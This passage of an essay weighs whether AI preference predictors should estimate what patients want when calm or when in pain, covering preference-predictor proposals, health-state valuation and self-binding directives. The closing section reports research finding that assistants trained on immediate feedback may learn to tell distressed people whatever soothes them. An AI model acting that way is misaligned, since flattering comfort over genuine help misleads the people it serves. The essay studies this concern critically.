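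Some care preferences are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for about six months after they fell ill. Of those who rated the importance of being comfortable each time they were asked, 86% gave stable answers, compared with 61% for extending life. A model trained on calm people's answers may therefore predict reasonably well whether someone wants to be comfortable, but be less accurate about how much time they would trade for comfort. The study began after the illness, though, so it can't show how these people would have answered while well.

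*Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found 39 studies of how end-of-life care preferences change, but only eight measured them before and after a particular event. A developer would need this before-and-after design to tell Ana and Ben apart.

Earp and colleagues propose something close to it. They acknowledge that the usual test compares a predictor's output with competent people's answers to hypothetical scenarios, and suggest also studying, where possible, people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers would make predictions from data gathered earlier, then compare them with what the patients said shortly before losing capacity and after recovering. The answers given shortly before would be an improvement because they would come from people who are already ill. The later answers would have the same problems as any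 memory of pain, and Earp and colleagues add that illness may have changed the person who gives them.

### Are personalised predictors unhelpful or unnecessary?

The best-developed recent criticism of the P4, Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), doesn't depend on projection bias. It starts from the requirement that the tool's predictions should be accurate and should rest on the patient's own values rather than on statistics about similar people. A patient's emails and records either contain evidence of those values that bears on the decision, or they don't.

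If a patient's messages show what they would want, Marchegiani argues, doctors and relatives could read them directly, and the P4 is unnecessary. The P4 is also worse than the messages themselves, because training a model on a message strips out when the patient wrote it, to whom, and whether it was a joke. If the messages contain no such evidence, the P4 still produces an answer from patterns in its general training. That answer is a statistical guess about similar people, written in the patient's own style, and relatives could easily mistake it for something more personal.

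Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search the patient's records for relevant passages and quote them with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh the passages themselves.

Losing context is especially serious for wants that depend on how a person feels at the time. Suppose Ana once wrote "never give me that stuff again". It matters a great deal whether she wrote it while vomiting after a dose or five years later in a discussion of opioid addiction. A retriever would keep the date, so a doctor could check it against her hospital stays.

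A retriever can find only what the patient wrote. If Ana discussed opioids only when she was calm, it would give her family a well-documented version of her own forecast of what she would want in pain. It would not show how much pain changes what people want, and for a patient who has left no record of being in pain, that can only be estimated from other patients. Marchegiani would object that such an estimate does not express Ana's values. That seems right about a religious refusal of blood, where guessing from demographics would be disrespectful, but it is less convincing about sensitivity to pain, which is not one of Ana's commitments. A doctor who tells her before surgery how many earlier patients changed their minds is also using statistics, and she might be grateful for them.

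The evidence can also be partial. Ana may never have mentioned morphine, but her records could show that she gave up one painkiller because it made her foggy, went back to work early after her wrist healed, and asked for an epidural halfway through labour. A doctor who read all three would still have to decide how much each one counts. A model might weigh hundreds of such details better than an exhausted relative could, but this needs testing, and existing experiments have mostly used calm people's answers.

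Earp and colleagues finished their defence before Marchegiani's paper appeared, so they were answering earlier critics, some of whom raised similar points. Some critics worry that a model will fall back on its general training. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers train it and that only testing can settle how serious the problem is. They also suggest that a P4 could give reasons that people can check, such as an old email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. A P4 that did this reliably would do much of what the retriever does, although the reason a language model gives may not be what produced its prediction.

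They cite as encouragement a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Replying to an earlier use of the same study, Marchegiani says the researchers put each interview in the model's prompt, where years of emails would not fit. Ana's case poses a further difficulty, because both sets of answers presumably came from people who were reasonably calm.

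Some critics had objected that patients, when calm, predict their own future wants badly. Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 has to be compared with what is available now, and that the objection, taken to its extreme, would rule out advance directives as well. This is a good reply when the P4 is compared with relatives, who mostly rely on the same calm evidence. It is weaker when the P4 is compared with a tool that also learned from patients in pain. The P4 proposal doesn't rule out learning from such patients, and Earp and colleagues mention that a P4 could use data from a patient's last weeks or months, when the patient may already have been ill.

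Earp and colleagues also say that a P4 should leave out choices a person would make out of irrational fear, weakness of will or a temporary emotional state, and identify treatments that fit the person's deeper values. A morbid fear of needles, for example, should not lead doctors to withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient. On this view, calm answers look like a better target, but whether severe pain should be treated like the fear of needles is an ethical question that can't be answered by measuring accuracy.

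Even a tool meant to capture only deeper values would need some information about pain. Ana may care about both staying clear-headed and not suffering needlessly. Her calm answers can show this, but not how much pain it takes before the second outweighs the first. In the invented example, the value of a dose passes zero at a pain of 6 for Ana and 10 for Ben.

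## When a person's calm and affected preferences conflict, which should be estimated?

Suppose the surgeon had correctly told Ana before the operation that on the second night her pain would reach 8 and she would value a dose of morphine at $20. Suppose she believed this and still refused opioids, because she didn't want somebody in that much pain making the decision. Her forecast would contain no projection bias, but calm Ana and Ana in pain would still want opposite things. Even perfect predictions of both preferences would not show which one her assistant should follow.

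Developers choose between calm and affected preferences when they decide whether to score a tool against advance answers or against requests at the bedside, even if they never discuss the choice. Either tool could be very accurate and still estimate the wrong preference.

### Is the pain informing Ana or distorting her judgement?

Ana's pain is relevant to only one of her two reasons for refusing opioids. She wanted to avoid a foggy morning, and she can now weigh that against how bad the night is, which she could only guess at before. But the pain gives her no evidence about the risk of dependence, which hasn't changed since the surgeon explained it.

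So her reasons matter as well as her request. If she says "I'm still worried about getting hooked, but I can't do another night like this", she has probably learned something from the pain. If she says that dependence no longer matters and can't say why, the pain may simply have pushed it out of her mind. An assistant that saw only her request couldn't tell these cases apart.

Someone who calmly refuses pain relief may know how bad the pain will be. In *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, the philosopher Reynolds points out that quite a few women go out of their way to give birth without medication, in effect seeking to experience the pain more fully. A woman who asks for an epidural halfway through may have learned that labour is worse than she thought, or she may have known roughly how bad it would be and wanted to go through it anyway.

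Craving looks different, because many people reject the desire. Charlie T. knew that finding heroin would be disastrous even as he rushed out to do it, so he had learned nothing from the craving that he could use to defend his choice. Each lapse by the drinkers Wyant and colleagues followed also went against the drinker's own goal. It is much easier to imagine Ana saying next week that she was glad she had the morphine.

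This contrast has exceptions. The smokers in Sayette and Loewenstein's experiment had no interest in quitting, so they would have had little reason to disown their wish for a cigarette. A patient who became dependent after surgery might bitterly regret giving up her refusal. The kind of state someone is in gives a reasonable first guess about whether to trust the wish, but it can't settle the question for a particular person.

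### How health economists put a value on illness

Health economists have to settle a version of this question. Public bodies that pay for treatments need a numerical rating of how good or bad each health condition is, and healthy people often rate a condition differently from patients who have it.

One common way to get the number is time trade-off. As *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis* describes it, people compare a fixed number of years in some condition with a variable number of years in another, usually full health. If someone finds ten years with a painful knee and seven years in full health equally good, the value of life with the knee is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. Multiplying that value by the years spent in the condition gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years with the knee count as seven QALYs.

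In the dialysis study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39 and patients rated it at 0.56. The table shows what each rating would imply for two treatments if it were a time trade-off value. One treatment keeps a patient alive on dialysis for ten years. The other is an imaginary cure that gives full health to someone who would otherwise have spent ten years on dialysis.

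| Treatment | QALYs gained, healthy people's value | QALYs gained, patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years alive on dialysis | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Ten years of full health instead of dialysis | 6.1 | 4.4 |

Using patients' values instead of healthy people's makes it look more worthwhile to keep patients alive and less worthwhile to cure them. If the cure cost $100,000, each QALY would cost about $16,000 on healthy people's values and about $23,000 on patients' values. A patient group campaigning for the cure might well prefer to use healthy people's values, which rate life with the condition lower.

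Patients do not always rate their condition as less bad than the public does. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* found that the general public consistently valued life with the disease lower than survivors did, in line with earlier work on breast cancer. But it also cites a time trade-off study in which the public valued the same described states higher than colorectal and breast cancer patients did.

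### Why patients and healthy people disagree

One explanation is that healthy people underestimate how much patients adapt. People on dialysis reorganise their week, get better at managing the treatment and find other things to enjoy.

Another explanation is that healthy people think narrowly about what they would lose. Reynolds cites research on "focalism", the tendency to concentrate on one event and overlook the rest of a person's life. Someone who imagines being paralysed thinks of the accident and the stairs, and probably not of an ordinary day at work three years later.

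The two groups might also just use the scale differently, though the dialysis evidence counts against this. Time trade-off avoids part of the problem by asking for years of life instead of points, but it treats every year as equally valuable. Maksimovic and colleagues found economists who argue that a year becomes more valuable near the end of life, because of hope. We may therefore learn little about how good a month will be from a dying patient's refusal to give it up.

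Whose number to use depends on which explanation is right. If healthy people are overlooking most of a patient's life, their figure is mistaken and the patients' is better. If the groups only use the scale differently, there is no real disagreement to resolve. Adaptation is harder to judge. Part of it is learning how to live well with an illness, something healthy people don't know, but part of it may be expecting less. A man who can't leave his flat because the building has no ramp may be fairly content after a few years, but that isn't a reason not to build one.

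### Reynolds's case against outsiders' intuitions

Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life. Researchers call this the "disability paradox" because outsiders find it hard to believe. Reynolds argues that it is a paradox only for someone who trusts the outsiders' intuition, and that this intuition should be doubted. Becoming paraplegic is very hard and can bring depression and suicidal thoughts, especially in the first two to three years, but many people later find new ways of living well. Most wheelchair users experience the chair as a source of freedom, though outsiders tend to see it as confining.

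On this account, outsiders judge a whole life by its worst moment, such as the accident or the amputation. Reynolds adds that explaining away what disabled people say about their own lives, for example as the result of lowered expectations, unjustly treats them as people who don't know what they are talking about. Reynolds concludes that outsiders should avoid sweeping judgements about such lives and defer to those who have lived them.

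The argument is convincing about long-lasting conditions, but it is less helpful to Ana than it first appears, because Reynolds separates lasting ways of living from brief, painful events and defends the testimony of people who have had time to adjust. Somebody who became paraplegic two weeks ago, or even six months ago, is not yet an expert on living with paraplegia, and Reynolds thinks we should assess their despair in light of what longer-term wheelchair users report. Ana on her second night is more like the newly injured person. Reynolds also accepts that lasting nerve pain might make a life go worse, and does not treat anyone's testimony as conclusive.

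It goes a little too far to call the lowered-expectations explanation mere prejudice. We can believe the man in the flat when he says his life is good and still think this is partly because he expects less. But the burden of proof does seem to belong to whoever offers that explanation. If a patient is happier than an assistant predicted, the assistant should not assume that the patient has merely lowered their expectations.

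### How countries have chosen

Most agencies that assess treatments use the public's values. According to the cystic fibrosis study, the British and Canadian agencies and the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review in the United States require them wherever possible. Patients describe their own health in a questionnaire, usually EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers then use a "value set" to turn the answers into a single number, and the argument is about who should supply the values in that set.

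*Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* gives the reasons for two views on whose values to use. The EuroQol Group, which is responsible for the questionnaire, favours the general public's values because taxpayers fund health services. The Swedish agency has favoured those of people who have the condition, because they know it best and because values ought to reflect how people adapt to it.

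The UK has just renewed its choice to value health states by asking the public. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt a new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, from the drug industry's trade association, the ABPI. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) describes how researchers produced the set from time trade-off interviews about 102 health states with a representative sample of the public. In *Better data for better decisions*, NICE explains that the values reflect what society considers important about quality of life.

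*Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013) instead derived values from people's ratings of the health they were actually in. More than 45,000 people took part, according to *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*, and the time trade-off values run from 0.34 for the worst state on the questionnaire to 0.97 for the best. Such experience-based values tend to be higher than the public's and to give more weight to mental health. They probably underrepresent people in the very worst states, who are presumably the least able to answer a survey.

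*Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), the general guidelines of TLV, the Swedish agency that decides which medicines to subsidise, took effect on 1 October. They require quality-of-life values to start from asking patients in the condition how they experience their health. Companies may ask patients directly, for example with time trade-off, or use a questionnaire, but must then state which valuation system they applied. The older advice explicitly preferred patients' own valuations to a public value set. The new guidelines do not rule out a public set, but this may not be a change of policy, because TLV said in its proposal for them, *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025), that it was already applying these criteria.

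Some US federal programmes avoid the question because they are banned from using QALYs. *Public deliberation on health gain measures* reports that the ban reflects concern about discrimination against disabled people. The table shows the source of this concern, since ten more years of life on dialysis count for less than ten years in full health whichever group's value is used. The same article notes that the drug industry funds many of the patient groups that oppose QALYs, and that its own participants liked QALYs best.

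The main argument for public values is that taxpayers may have a claim to decide how to spend a health budget. That argument doesn't apply to Ana's assistant, because taxpayers have no claim to decide how much Ana should mind her own pain. The argument that patients know their condition best does apply, but value sets measure how people feel about living in a health state, and the second night after surgery is only a short episode.

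### Whose preference has authority?

Some people would side with calm Ana because she can consider her work, her fear of dependence and the months ahead together, while Ana in pain can barely think past the next hour. Calm Ana will also be around for much longer and will live with the consequences. But refusing is easy while she is calm, and she will have to keep to that decision in a state she has never experienced.

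Others would follow the preferences Ana has in pain, because only Ana in pain has to bear it and knows firsthand how much relief matters. Minnesota's law on opioid refusals is consistent with this view, since a patient can revoke the refusal at any time. But the same reasoning would mean letting Charlie T.'s preferences during a craving decide how he lives. Ana in pain is also a poor judge of what she will want once she has recovered.

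A more cautious view, close to that of Bernheim and Rangel, counts only what a person would endorse both when calm and when affected. This works well when somebody can find an option the person accepts in both states. For example, Ana might agree while calm to start without opioids but have one available, as one patient Aljohani and colleagues interviewed did. When no such option exists, the view doesn't settle what to do, and in practice Ana goes without opioids.

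On the remaining view, the answer depends on whether the state informs or distorts the person's judgment. The assistant should then try to estimate what Ana would want if she kept what she had learned from the pain and regained the attention she had lost to it. This view fits the cases best because it can honour both a request for morphine after surgery and a smoker's resolution to quit without treating them as alike. It also gives a reason for respecting each, which matters for the cases in between.

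Its weakness is that someone has to decide which changes count as distortion. That person is usually calm, and calm people tend to see distortion in anyone who disagrees with them while upset. Asking Ana afterwards helps only a little, because people may approve of most things that have already happened to them. Most of the Brazilian dental patients, for example, stood by their schedule afterwards. Ana's reasons at the time are probably better evidence, along with what earlier patients said after their pain had eased but while they still remembered it.

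While Ana can decide, the decision is hers, and none of this permits an assistant to overrule her. The assistant can help by giving her both estimates and explaining why they differ: "Before the operation you were worried about dependence. Most people with pain like yours took a dose and were glad of it." The choice of which preference to estimate matters most when she cannot decide, because the estimate may then determine what happens to her.

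### Directives that bind a later self

Psychiatrists and their patients use self-binding directives to put calm preferences first. In such a directive, someone with a recurring mental illness agrees in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis, even if they refuse it then. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them.

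*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient and a representative of the treatment team both sign the document, and that the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. This is the opposite of Minnesota's rule. For example, a hypothetical woman with bipolar disorder who has twice emptied her savings during manic episodes might write that if she stops sleeping and starts making large purchases, the team should admit her to hospital, whatever she says at the time.

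The hardest part is deciding when a self-binding directive applies. The main concern in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* is how to be sure that a person has lost the capacity to decide, when the directive is meant to get them treated early. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a model in which the directive helps staff assess capacity, and they may enforce it only if they find that the person lacks capacity. A person's own account of their warning signs would then be evidence that they are becoming ill, but it would not be enough by itself to override them.

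The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few patients have completed one and that compulsory care is rarely based on one. German law doesn't explicitly provide for them. The low numbers could mean that patients don't want to bind themselves, or that the paperwork and legal uncertainty put people off, so they are poor evidence of whether the directives are a good idea.

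Some writers have proposed similar contracts for addiction that would take effect when a person wants to give in to a craving. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. That makes them much harder to justify than a directive that takes effect only when the person loses capacity, because the person refusing help can still understand the choice.

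A calm person's instruction carries more weight if she has already been through the state it covers and has had time to reflect on it. The woman with bipolar disorder has been manic before, knows what she did and has had years to consider it. Ana signed her refusal before her first major operation. If she signed another before surgery on her other knee, having lived through that second night, her assistant would have much better reason to hold her to it. Even then, severe pain rarely removes all capacity to decide, so under the rule used in the bipolar case, staff would usually have to accept a change of mind.

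### Advice for now and advice for later

AI developers face the same choice when they train assistants on people's reactions. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) observe in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* that people judge advice by what it does for them over time, while assistants are trained on feedback people give as they read it. A system trained on that feedback could learn to tell a frightened person whatever is most soothing.

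To see how much the two differ, the researchers asked people with experience of giving advice to read posts from people seeking it and rank several AI replies to each post twice. They ranked the replies once by what the post's writer would most want now, such as comfort and relief, and once by what would help them make progress, even if it was less comforting.

In their second study, 159 people compared a small open model with three versions that the researchers had trained further. Participants put the most heavily trained version above the original 49.5% of the time when judging what the writer would want now, and 56.3% of the time when judging longer-term help, a difference of 6.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0). That version came last of the four on the first question, where all four were very close, and first on the second.

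In an earlier study with 178 different people, Kumar and colleagues found almost no gap between rankings of replies by what the writer would want now and by longer-term help. Three models trained to imitate human replies beat the original in only 23 to 25% of the first rankings and 25 to 26% of the second. Their replies were often harsh or enabling, and people disliked them in both rankings. The two rankings may differ only among replies that are already reasonably good.

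A gap of about seven points is modest, and the wording of the questions probably enlarged it, because people read that one kind of advice comforts and the other may not. Raters also thought the version they ranked best for longer-term help was slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, so "longer-term help" did not simply mean better advice to them.

Both rankings came from calm strangers, not from the people who had written asking for help. The strangers guessed what somebody in distress wanted and then what would be good for them, and this kind of forecast goes wrong for pain and craving. The real gap between the two could be much larger, or could run in the opposite direction. Measuring it would mean asking the writers, once while they were still upset and again some months later.
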